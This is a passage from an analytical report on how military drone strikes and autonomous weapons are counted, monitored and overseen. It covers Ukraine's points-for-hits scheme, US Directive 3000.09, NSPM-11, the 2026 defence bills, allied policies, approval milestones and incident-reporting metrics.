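| March 2026 | over 151,200 | over 35,300 |
| October 2026 | 257,264 | over 41,000 |

All of these figures come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, a party to the war. The ministry published the first two rows in *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results* and *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026). The October figures appear in Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, and in Ukrinform's *У жовтні Сили оборони ліквідували майже 24 тисячі російських загарбників*, which adds that nearly 24,000 of the 41,000 died. By 19 November the ministry claimed over 2 million hits for the year. Averre notes that a hit does not mean the target was destroyed, and an analyst told the Washington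 Post that it is unclear how many of the wounded return to fight.

Monthly hits rose by 70% between March and October, but this doesn't show that the drones became 70% more effective. The ministry does not compare the hits with the number of drones launched. It has also been adding new kinds of operation to the scheme, such as shooting down attack drones. Troops made up about 23% of the hits in March and 16% in October, so most of the growth came from other targets.

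The count also depends on the weather. *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the drone forces' daily count fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November 2026, when Russian troops attacked under fog. The defenders presumably needed their drones more that day. Fog makes it harder both to hit a soldier and to film the hit, so a lower count could reflect fewer hits, fewer filmed hits, or both.

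Video is much better evidence than a pilot's word, but it still needs checking. In *Destruction rating*, Butusov describes a brigade that reported the highest total of any unit in its area in December 2024. It had counted some dead soldiers several times and claimed two four-man assault groups whose destruction "did not actually occur" and an undamaged armoured vehicle. Officials deducted 300 points, equivalent to about 50 dead soldiers at the rate then in use. Control in Kyiv had weakened that month because it was unclear who was in charge of the checkers. Neighbouring units reported the problem. They knew the area and had a reason to look because they were competing for the same drones.

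### What the points do to the choice of target

Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reports that units of Ukraine's National Guard held over 1.7 million points for combat results in November 2026, worth $195 million. That is about $115 per point. About 95% of the units that operate drones take part in the points system.

At first, crews earned two points for killing a soldier and 40 for destroying a tank. Some chased armoured vehicles while ignoring infantry who were getting dangerously close, according to Shevko. The government raised the value of a soldier to six points in October 2024, and Barker reports a value of 12 a year later. The ministry credits the higher value with "measurable improvements" in the number of troops hit.

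The change in points probably had some effect, but Russian tactics changed at the same time. Brave1's chief executive told the Washington Post that Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and was sending forward small groups of infantry. Drone crews would have hit more soldiers and fewer tanks even if the points had stayed the same.

Critics now think the scheme has overcorrected. Ryan O'Leary, an American who commanded a Ukrainian company, says in Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* that points for infantry draw drones away from the supply vehicles and drone crews 10 to 40 km behind the Russian front. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, confirmed part of this. Infantry made up 39% of his units' targets, compared with a planned 30%, and the average strike landed only 1.44 km deep. But he blamed a shortage of units and the army's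 corps commanders, who all ask for strikes on infantry. Another officer pointed to Russian jamming, which stops many drones from getting any deeper.

Commanders can also override the incentive. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* quotes one who said his unit sometimes has orders to destroy low-value targets, and that those orders come before the points. Low (2026) quotes a participant who thinks the points make soldiers pursue the General Staff's priorities instead of whatever is easiest to hit. This evidence doesn't show how much of the shift to infantry targets the points caused. The ministry could find out more by changing a point value in some sectors a month before the others.

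*Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that Ukraine announced on 4 December 2026 that short-range air-defence units would earn five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone as for a propeller-driven one. If the share of incoming jet drones that these units shoot down then rises faster than the share of propeller drones, the extra points may be part of the reason. The number shot down would be a poor measure because it also rises when Russia launches more drones.

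The smaller distortions are easier to trace to the scheme. A soldier told the BBC that units waste time claiming each other's hits, and that they attack already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Shevko reports that some units withhold intelligence from their neighbours and others move drones away from quiet sectors. One of Barker's pilots burned a raft that Russian troops could have used to cross a river, but earned no points because rafts were not on the list.

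Some of the most important results may never fit on such a list. Vitaliy Deynega, founder of a large Ukrainian military charity, points out in dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints* that no unit earns points for keeping a town from being surrounded. He worries that units now take their priorities from the table of values instead of from their commander. The ministry has responded by adjusting the table. Since April 2026 a Russian drone operator has been worth twice as many points as an infantryman, and the ministry has also planned extra points for strikes at longer range. These changes are sensible, but each is a new guess about what matters, and crews will adapt to it.

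The points may also affect future autonomous weapons. Developers train target-recognition models on about five million labelled battlefield images, most of them from Delta. If crews concentrate on targets that earn points and discard flights they cannot confirm, the archive will contain many images of soldiers near the front and few of anything that earns no points.

### Measuring harm and restraint

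Counting strikes penalises a unit for holding back. Suppose two units each get 100 chances to attack, and in 90 of them the target is genuine. The first unit attacks every time and makes ten mistakes. The second calls off 20 doubtful attacks, ten of which would have been mistakes, and makes 80 correct ones. At 10 points per correct hit, the first unit earns 900 points and the second 800. The first will probably look faster too, because it spent no time on doubtful cases.

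Deducting more than 10 points for each wrong attack would put the second unit ahead. But the units supply the videos, so a deduction gives them a reason to withhold those that show mistakes. The recorded number of wrong attacks might then fall while the real number stayed the same.

Someone outside the unit has to measure civilian harm. Three figures are useful together: the number of civilians killed or injured, that number per 100 strikes, and the share of strikes that anyone investigated. The third shows how far to trust the other two. If a force reports no civilian harm in 1,000 strikes but investigated only 50, its record is roughly as informative as 50 strikes without civilian harm, so as many as about 6% of all its strikes could still have harmed civilians. Drone video is a weak source because it does not show who was inside a building. Hospital records, residents' accounts and later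 satellite images can help, but they may take weeks to collect.

Videos collected for points could at least support such investigations. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One*, a legal analysis, argues that the scheme shows how obeying the law of war can also make a force more effective. But the people reviewing the videos would have to check for possible violations as well as hits. The Washington Post describes one submission in which a Russian soldier sees the drone, throws his hands above his head and starts to run before the video cuts out. An analyst needs to know whether the drone hit him to award points, but a lawyer would also want to know whether he was trying to surrender.

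Monitoring systems should count aborted strikes separately and record the reason for each, because they are the clearest sign that a person or an onboard check is preventing mistakes. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* says that automatic warning systems can pause an attack when they detect civilians, but it gives no data on how often they do. A raw count is ambiguous in the same way as an operator's override rate, since many aborts could mean either that crews are careful or that the weapon often selects the wrong targets. Reviewers need to check a sample to estimate how many of the aborted attacks would have been wrong.

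Faster detection can also help operators hold fire. Manson describes an American analyst who, just before a drone strike, took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. This is one clip, chosen afterwards, and it does not show how often Maven detects people who are not there. Still, shortening the time from a civilian's appearance to an alert is a better goal than shortening the time from detection to attack, and a force could measure both from the same log.

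Ukraine already rewards some results other than destruction. Capturing a soldier with the help of a drone earned 120 points in 2025, ten times as many as killing one, and ground robots evacuated a record 598 people in October 2026. Ukraine could also award points for justified aborts, but this would work only with independent checks, because crews would have an incentive to invent such aborts.

Auditing a random sample makes those checks practical. If auditors pick 300 of October's 257,264 claimed hits at random and find no false claims, the false-claim rate is probably below 1%, however large the total. A rate just under 1% could still mean over 2,500 false hits. The auditors should also draw some cases from launch records, because a sample of claimed hits excludes strikes that a unit chose not to report.

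A national sample would probably miss one dishonest brigade, but 300 checks for each of 400 units would total 120,000 a month. Auditors could instead aim to detect only serious cheating. If 10% of a unit's claims are false, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, and checking all 400 units this way would take 11,600 checks a month.

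## Government rules and milestones for monitoring

In the United States, most requirements for the kinds of testing, logging and auditing described so far come from Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy. It binds the department's staff, but the secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

Congress has put much less into law. Its defence act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to demonstrate near real-time monitoring on some weapon platforms. The act's other provisions include a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons and a framework for assessing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Several bills from 2026 would go much further, but they were still proposals as of 8 December.

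### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but never defines them. It is more specific about the operator's screen and controls. Trained operators must be able to tell which actions they have to perform and which the weapon will perform by itself. They must also get clear feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive sets no numerical limits for these requirements, such as a maximum delay for a stop order.

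The directive also does not require anyone to watch an autonomous weapon during its mission, although the weapon must operate within the time and area limits its commander sets.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Maven and the eight surveillance drones in Sahoo's river-crossing scenario therefore seem to fall outside it, although either could supply the target for a strike.

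Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows for human judgment, limits engagements in time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also check for test plans and a preliminary legal review. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The three officials then look for results, including tests against realistic enemy countermeasures, proof that operators can use the controls, and a completed legal review.

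At this second review, the officials must also verify the weapon's monitoring regime, which is meant to catch changes over days and months rather than to supervise a mission live. The directive doesn't specify what to measure, how often to check or how large a change should cause concern, so a programme that promised a yearly report might pass, as would one with daily statistical tests.

Many existing weapons don't need these reviews. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some non-lethal weapons that act only against equipment. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed or uncrewed vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. A Patriot battery protecting a base in auto-fire mode would probably qualify for this exemption. The exemption is reasonable for a weapon that shoots only at missiles, but in 2003 a Patriot's software misclassified a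 crewed Tornado aircraft as a missile.

The hypothetical harbour gun described earlier might not qualify as operator-supervised, because its stop orders may arrive too late. A navy would have to measure that delay to know whether the gun needs a senior review.

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The service that owns an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, exempt or not, must also monitor for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. But no senior official has to confirm before fielding an exempt weapon that the service has arranged this monitoring.

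In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews. A weapon could then enter service without a senior-level check of its monitoring, although the owner's general duties to test and monitor would remain. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. Adding one would be a simple improvement, since a weapon fielded to meet an urgent need may still be in use two years later.

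### When a change requires new tests

The directive requires engineers to retest a weapon after a change. They should use automated tests and simulation where they can, and look for new "operating states", which describe what the weapon is doing.

Suppose a patrol boat has four states: patrol, track, attack and return. Each could lead to any of the other three, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible transitions, and the designers allow only some of them. Adding a fifth state, "lost link", raises the number to 5 × 4 = 20. The Pentagon's test office can require separate tests for the new state, and a test of the whole system if the permitted transitions change. An update that lets the boat go from "lost link" to "attack" might alter only one line of code, but the boat could then attack with nobody able to stop it.

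A modified weapon needs both senior reviews again if it differs substantially from the approved version in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely countermeasures. Because the comparison is with the version that officials approved, small changes can add up. If engineers update a recognition model every two weeks, none of the 26 updates in a year may be substantial alone, but the last version may differ greatly from the first. Someone has to keep comparing new versions with the approved one, but the directive doesn't say who. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs a new review, but only when a service or agency asks.

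This rule also covers modified weapons. If the weapon stays the same but an enemy invents a good decoy, the weapon's owner must consider more tests, though it is unclear whether the senior approval lapses. For civilians near the front, a new decoy is as dangerous as a change to the weapon.

Retesting delays urgent repairs. Before fielding, tests must show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. At Dhahran in 1991 the corrected Patriot software arrived a day late. A force could run a short set of safety tests on emergency fixes and the full set afterwards, but it should choose the short set in advance.

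### The 2026 order to update the directive

In memorandum NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump called for all AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. Targeting software such as Maven should therefore meet this standard even though Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover it. But the memorandum doesn't specify how fast a correction must be or what records to keep.

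It left much of the detail to later documents. The secretary of defense had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and must review it every year after that. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due within 120 days, by 3 October.

No updated directive appears to be public three months after the deadline. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The department may be late, or it may have issued an unpublished version. Either way, the update's monitoring provisions are unknown, and the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

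Former officials saw little reason for alarm in the memorandum itself. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he didn't see it as "a dramatic break". Michael Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies and co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier, agreed that it showed more continuity than change. The 2023 directive supports them on controllability, since it already includes a principle that people should be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves. Breaking Defense cautions that the safeguards will depend heavily on the updated directive. The requirement to verify a monitoring regime before fielding a system is the one to look for, because an update could drop it while keeping all the general principles.

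The memorandum also requires the government's knowledge and approval before a company disables or materially modifies an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This helps monitoring, since a supplier's unannounced update would make earlier test results unreliable. But it also prevents a supplier that discovers misuse from switching the system off on its own. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

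### What the 2026 bills would add

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* is the most detailed Senate proposal on monitoring. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee used substantial parts of Kelly's bill in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Most of the committee's language came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it.

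| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (policy) | Kelly's bill (proposal) | Senate committee's draft (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | Not required for every weapon | Required "when appropriate given system design" | Systems must allow it |
| Stopping an attack | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Ability to intervene or terminate, with the same qualification | Ability to intervene or terminate |
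| Data for the operator | Transparent feedback on status | Enough about status and decision logic to keep control | Adequate monitoring data |
| Records | Auditable technology and data sources | Target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions | Target-selection data and logic |
| Review before fielding | Three senior officials | Certification by the director of the test office | The existing review, written into law |

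Kelly's bill would improve on the directive most in record-keeping. Records would have to cover what both the operators and the machine did, and be good enough for someone to review an engagement afterwards. The bill doesn't mention recording what was on the operator's screen, which investigators also need.

The supervision requirements are weaker than they look. All the design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision, intervention and manual control also depend on what is appropriate for the system's design. A company could build a drone with no data link and then argue that supervision is inappropriate for that design. A better rule would require the designer to show why the mission needs a drone that nobody can supervise.

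Kelly would also require a way to take manual control when a system is jammed. This is feasible on a crewed aircraft but usually not on a drone whose radio link is jammed, where an onboard backup controller would be more useful.

The certification rule is stronger. The director of the test office would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the Pentagon fielded it. An independent team would first try to deceive and disrupt the weapon under realistic conditions, including jamming. The director would also have 18 months to publish testing standards, with benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. These benchmarks could supply some of the numbers the directive lacks.

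Certification would also require retesting after a significant software update or a change in operating environment. Kelly's bill therefore covers an unchanged weapon used in new conditions, a case on which the directive is unclear. But the bill makes retesting part of a certificate that the director issues before fielding, and doesn't specify whether a weapon already in service must stop operating until it passes. Operator-supervised weapons would apparently not need this certificate, so a Patriot-like battery could avoid this review as well.

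Even if the committee's draft added nothing to the directive, enacting it would prevent a secretary of defense from removing the senior review by issuing a new policy. The committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

A House subcommittee proposed that the Pentagon rewrite its own policy. The May 2026 version of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have required updated rules on approval, oversight, testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid retesting. The rules would have covered software that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, closing the gap that leaves out Maven. The weakness of this approach is that the Pentagon would still choose how strict to be. The subcommittee also proposed a programme for reporting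 AI incidents, and both Kelly and the Senate committee wanted a central store of incident records.

### What the final defence bill kept

House and Senate negotiators normally merge their drafts into one text near the end of the year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), printed on 8 December, is the merged text for fiscal year 2027.

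It is unclear whether the provisions on supervision, monitoring data, record-keeping and incident reporting survived. None of them appears among the section headings in the first two titles, on procurement and on research and testing. That is only weak evidence that they were dropped, because the House subcommittee had put its incident programme and its update of Directive 3000.09 in Title XV, on cyberspace. It is also unclear whether the Senate committee's plan to write the senior review into law survived.

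One monitoring measure probably did survive, a follow-up to the 2026 act's demonstration of near real-time monitoring. The House subcommittee's draft, under the heading "Weapon System Platform Modernization and Cyber Hardening", would have added at least three weapon platforms to the demonstration and extended it to September 2028. It would also have required the Pentagon to try feeding the monitoring data into its command, logistics and maintenance systems. The December text has a section with the same heading, though the negotiators may have changed what it requires. As the heading suggests, the section's main concern is cybersecurity. Such monitoring is useful for detecting intruders in a weapon's computer, but it won't detect targeting errors, such as mistaking a bus for a truck.

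Two other section headings directly concern autonomy. One section covers standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones, and the other covers "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed boats. Either could include monitoring, but the headings alone don't show whether it does.

### The test office and the new commands

Many of these rules depend on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic testing of weapons before and after they enter service. Under the 2023 directive, the office sets standards for the data that programmes collect from fielded weapons and can direct retesting after changes. The Senate committee would have made it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. Yet the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request proposed cutting the office's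 funding by two thirds.

Suppose the office can examine 90 software changes a year. If its capacity fell in line with its budget, it could examine 30. Ten weapons that were each updated every two weeks would produce 260 changes a year. The services do much of the testing themselves, so the office doesn't need to examine every change. But a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to accept weak evidence, and a smaller office would find it harder to object.

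The December text has one section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and another on an alternative way of testing some programmes. It is unclear whether Congress accepted the budget cut. The section headings do not show this, and Congress normally decides spending in separate legislation.

The Pentagon is creating new organisations to buy and use drones while the test office faces a smaller budget. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. The larger change is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component of it.

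A memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets tight deadlines for the command's planners: 31 December for talks with Congress about the command's authorities and 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander. None of the milestones she reports concerns testing or monitoring. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems rapidly while "winning the cost exchange". This aim is sensible for drones, but it gives the staff no reason to slow down to retest them.

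A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Arms Control Association says the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require a command for robotic and autonomous systems, but according to the committee's own summary, the draft would only permit one. If Congress passes no legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memorandum.

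The new command could also make it less clear who has to monitor a weapon. Directive 3000.09 gives that duty to the organisations that own weapons, and names the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. It mainly requires other combatant commanders to use weapons within their approved limits. Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", so it may develop and buy drones itself. If it does, the updated directive should add it to the list of owners. Otherwise, the command and a service could each assume that the other was monitoring a weapon for drift.

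### Britain, NATO and the UN talks

America's allies use similar language with small differences. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the main phrases. The November 2024 version of JSP 936, the British defence ministry's rules on AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's wider policy aims for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", the idea that Boardman and McNeish turned into requirements for suppliers. NATO's principles, from 2021 and revised in 2024, include "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

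The British word, "oversight", is probably the most demanding for monitoring because it suggests that somebody keeps paying attention after launch. A commander can exercise judgment entirely before launch, and an inquiry can hold her responsible even if she saw nothing afterward. But each country still decides how much attention is "appropriate". British and American officers could disagree about whether the same 30-second time budget complies, and neither country's phrase is specific enough to resolve the disagreement.

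These differences could matter when allies share equipment. If a British unit used an American patrol boat on a NATO operation, the boat might record only what its American owner required, and a British inquiry might need more. The two countries would have to agree before the boat sailed on what it would record and who could see the records.

JSP 936 and NATO's principles are not treaties. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a treaty that requires its parties, which include Britain but not the United States, to review whether new weapons are lawful. It doesn't expressly require them to monitor a weapon after that review.

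Diplomats have discussed a new agreement on autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out what an agreement might contain. The Cove cites a September 2025 joint statement in which 42 states told the group they were ready to start negotiations based on its draft text. But the group works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that most others support.

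It is unclear whether the review conference agreed to open negotiations. Even if it did, states would still have to finish and ratify a treaty, which usually takes years. For now, a force's monitoring duties come mainly from its own government.

### Milestones from design to retirement

The American directive's strongest requirements apply before a weapon enters service. It requires approval before development and again before fielding, but sets no expiry date for that approval. NSPM-11's yearly review applies to the directive, not to individual weapons. A weapon can therefore remain in service indefinitely on its original approval if nobody notices a substantial change.

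A yearly renewal would help if the approval expired unless someone signed it. Officials would then have to review the weapon's record, including how many of its strikes anyone had verified. Each approval should also state which measurements would reopen it, such as an alarm from a cumulative-sum test or a stop order that takes longer than the tested limit. Commanders will find it much easier to agree on such a limit before a war than to suspend a popular weapon during one.

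Retiring a system also needs a signature, because an inquiry may begin years after a strike. Investigators will then need the logs and a working copy of the model that made the decision. Another weapon may also use the same software and have the same faults.

In the table, "policy" marks milestones already in the 2023 directive. The other entries are proposals from Kelly's bill or suggestions that follow from the problems described above.

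| Milestone | Who signs | Evidence | What reopens the decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming an exemption, before development and again before fielding | No named official; the owner's head of acquisition would be suitable | Written account of the intended use, and the measured delay of a stop order if the weapon is operator-supervised | Any use outside the exemption | Policy; signatory and delay test suggested |
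| Formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Design that allows human judgment, limits on time and area, test plans, preliminary legal review | Substantial change in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures | Policy |
| Fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Realistic tests, final legal review, monitoring regime in place | The same substantial changes | Policy |
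| Operators' certification | Head of the owning service or agency | Training in the weapon's abilities and limits | A software update | Policy; trigger from Kelly's bill |
| Use in a particular operation | Combatant commander | Comparison of the operation with the tested conditions | New task, area or enemy countermeasure | Policy; signature suggested |
| Software update | Owning service, as the test office directs | Proof that safety features still work; tests of each new operating state | A failed test, or a new transition between states | Policy; signature suggested |
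| Sign of drift | Owning service, with the test office and the under secretary for research and engineering | Data from service compared with test results | An alarm at a limit set before fielding | Policy; signature and limit suggested |
| Yearly renewal | The officials who approved fielding | Error rates, share of strikes verified, all changes since approval | Approval expires if nobody signs | Suggested |
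| Return to service after a suspension | An official outside the unit and the programme | Known cause and a retested repair | The same failure happens again | Suggested |
| Retirement | Owning service | Archived logs and model versions; remaining weapons disabled | A new inquiry, or a fault in another weapon with the same software | Suggested |

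## Measuring accountability and reporting incidents

The signatures in a list of milestones show who approved a weapon, but not whether anyone can later explain what it did or whether anything changes after a mistake. A force can measure both by following its engagements from the decision to use the weapon through to the last repair.

### Following one engagement

In the hypothetical case where the harbour gun shot down the port's survey drone, an inquiry would first establish who authorised the shot. That was the officer who switched on automatic mode, since the supervisor's stop order could not have arrived in time. The inquiry would then check whether the log is complete and whether people outside the unit can work out from it what happened. It would also establish whether anyone reported the shot as an incident, how long investigators took to find the cause, and whether the navy then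 fixed it.

A force can turn each of these questions into a metric by asking it about many engagements. Suppose the navy has several such guns, which carried out 40 engagements in three months. The figures below are invented.

| Question | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Engagements with a named authoriser ÷ all engagements | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Is the record complete? | Engagements with every required log entry ÷ all engagements | 34 of 40 (85%) |
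| Can outsiders follow it? | Hours an outside team needs to reconstruct the events | Median of 5 hours |
| Did anyone report the fault? | Incidents reported ÷ all incidents found | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| When did investigators find the cause? | Days from the incident to a signed finding | Median of 45 days |
| What changed? | Corrections that inspectors confirmed ÷ corrections ordered | 4 of 9 (44%) |

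The third metric is measured with a drill. An inspector picks an engagement, often an uneventful one, and gives its log to a team that wasn't there. If five drills take 3, 4, 5, 6 and 40 hours, the median is 5 hours, but the 40-hour drill is the most useful to the navy. It may reveal a problem, such as a gun's clock being out of sync with its console's, that the navy might otherwise discover only after a death.

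### Why the figures look better than they are

A force should publish the rate of complete records for incidents separately, because the overall rate can hide gaps in incident records. Suppose 34 of 40 engagements (85%) have complete records, but four of the six incomplete records belong to the seven incidents. Then only 3 of 7 incidents (43%) have a complete record, compared with 31 of the 33 ordinary engagements (94%). This pattern is plausible, since a power cut or a jammed link can cause an incident and damage its log at the same time.

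The reporting rate depends on how hard anyone looked for unreported incidents. Crews reported four, and an audit found three more. Suppose the auditors reviewed all 40 engagements without knowing which ones the crews had reported. They found five incidents, of which the crews had reported two. So the auditors caught only two of the crews' four, or half, which suggests that they also missed about half of the rest. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

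total ≈ (reported by crews × found by auditors) ÷ found by both = 4 × 5 ÷ 2 = 10

If there were ten incidents, crews reported 40% of them and three remain unknown. The estimate of ten is rough because the numbers are so small. It also assumes that crews and auditors miss incidents independently. Both will tend to notice the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

Averaging only closed cases can understate the time to a finding. Suppose investigators closed five of seven cases after 12, 20, 31, 45 and 90 days, and the other two are still open after 150 and 200 days. The closed cases average about 40 days, and a force could keep that figure low by never closing a difficult case. The median of all seven is 45 days, however long the last two take.

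The corrections also need checking. In this example, the units had marked six of the nine as finished, but inspectors could confirm only four.

These weaknesses compound. If only reported incidents led to corrections, and units carried out 44% of those corrections, about a quarter of the known incidents (0.57 × 0.44) would lead to a lasting change. If there were ten incidents instead of seven, the share would be less than a fifth. Yet a briefing slide with only the first two metrics would show 95% and 85%.

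### The Pentagon's toolkit

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit includes a checklist that covers a project from the first idea to retirement. For systems in use, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists the steps for continuous monitoring. Teams should watch for drift, for changes in where and how people use the system, and for operators losing their skills. They should be able to switch off or roll back a system that misbehaves. They should also record near misses in an incident repository so that other projects can learn from them.

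This is a good list of things to think about. It covers people more fully than Directive 3000.09, which includes little about operators who forget how to do the job by hand. But the steps contain no numbers, so a team can "establish procedures" for monitoring and satisfy the checklist without finding out that its crews report only four incidents in seven.

The toolkit is still available. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes it as a minimum viable product that the office will keep updating. There is also a version for generative AI. It is harder to establish how much people use the toolkit, and there appears to be no public count of the entries in its incident repository.

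The best outside evidence comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, sent to Congress on 14 October 2026. In mid-2025, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI system or project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's principles for carrying out Responsible AI. Those four answers are hard to reconcile with CDAO's *RESPONSIBLE AI*, which states that the department does not deploy AI unless it is aligned with its ethical principles. GAO warns that these ten cases, out of at least 378, can't show how common the problem is.

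Part of the trouble is that few people are assigned to help. The office in charge had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, which is one person for every 126 reported uses of AI, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), and officials from four parts of the department said it could have helped with problems they had in that period. A Marine Corps respondent said the tools weren't available on classified networks, where much targeting work happens.

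The Pentagon's 2022 plan for putting its principles into practice had 64 lines of effort, 29 of which were still unfinished in April 2026. By the worked example's metric for corrections carried out, the Pentagon had therefore completed at most 55% in nearly four years.

Meanwhile, the department's priorities have shifted towards effectiveness. GAO notes that the January 2026 AI strategy told the department to use metrics that assess what new AI does for the mission. A force can collect these metrics and still be unable to identify who authorised a strike.

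### GAO's framework and DARPA's ASIMOV

GAO published its AI Accountability Framework in 2021. It sets out practices for governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions for an auditor to ask and procedures for checking the answers. Under monitoring, for example, an agency should plan how it will watch a system, set an acceptable range of drift, and document any corrective action.

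The framework has an advantage over the toolkit because it is written for outsiders. A project team fills in the toolkit about its own work, whereas an auditor using the framework can ask to see the drift data. The framework is still in use. GAO's August 2026 AI strategy links to it (GAO, 2026), and GAO recommends it to agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs. But GAO cannot order anyone to follow it, and the framework provides questions rather than scores. In a separate review of how agencies buy AI, officials at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, told GAO that they weren't prepared to collect lessons learned because their policies didn't require it.

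DARPA took a more ambitious approach with ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. In late 2024, the agency announced seven research teams, drawn from companies such as Lockheed Martin and one Australian university. They were to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Software would generate many scenarios between an easy case, such as a lone tank in a desert, and a hard one, such as a truck beside a crowded market.

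If that worked, it would help with accountability indirectly, because an inquiry could examine a commander's decision to use a weapon in a hard case when it was rated only for easy ones. But ASIMOV would rate weapons before they are used in combat, so its ratings couldn't show whether anyone reported or investigated a particular strike. The programme doesn't appear to have produced a public benchmark that an armed force applies to weapons in service, and it is unclear whether the work is continuing.

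### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an approach clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

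The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects accounts of errors and near misses from pilots, controllers and mechanics. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots had been reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes names before it shares anything. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents, which other investigators handle.

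NASA now receives around 100,000 aviation safety reports a year. A high count doesn't necessarily mean danger, because it depends on both how often something goes wrong and how willing people are to report it. Suppose a drone unit has 20 incidents in its first year and reports five. In its second year it has 15 and reports 12. Reports have more than doubled while incidents have fallen by a quarter. A general who promoted commanders for having few reports would penalize the unit's commander for this improvement.

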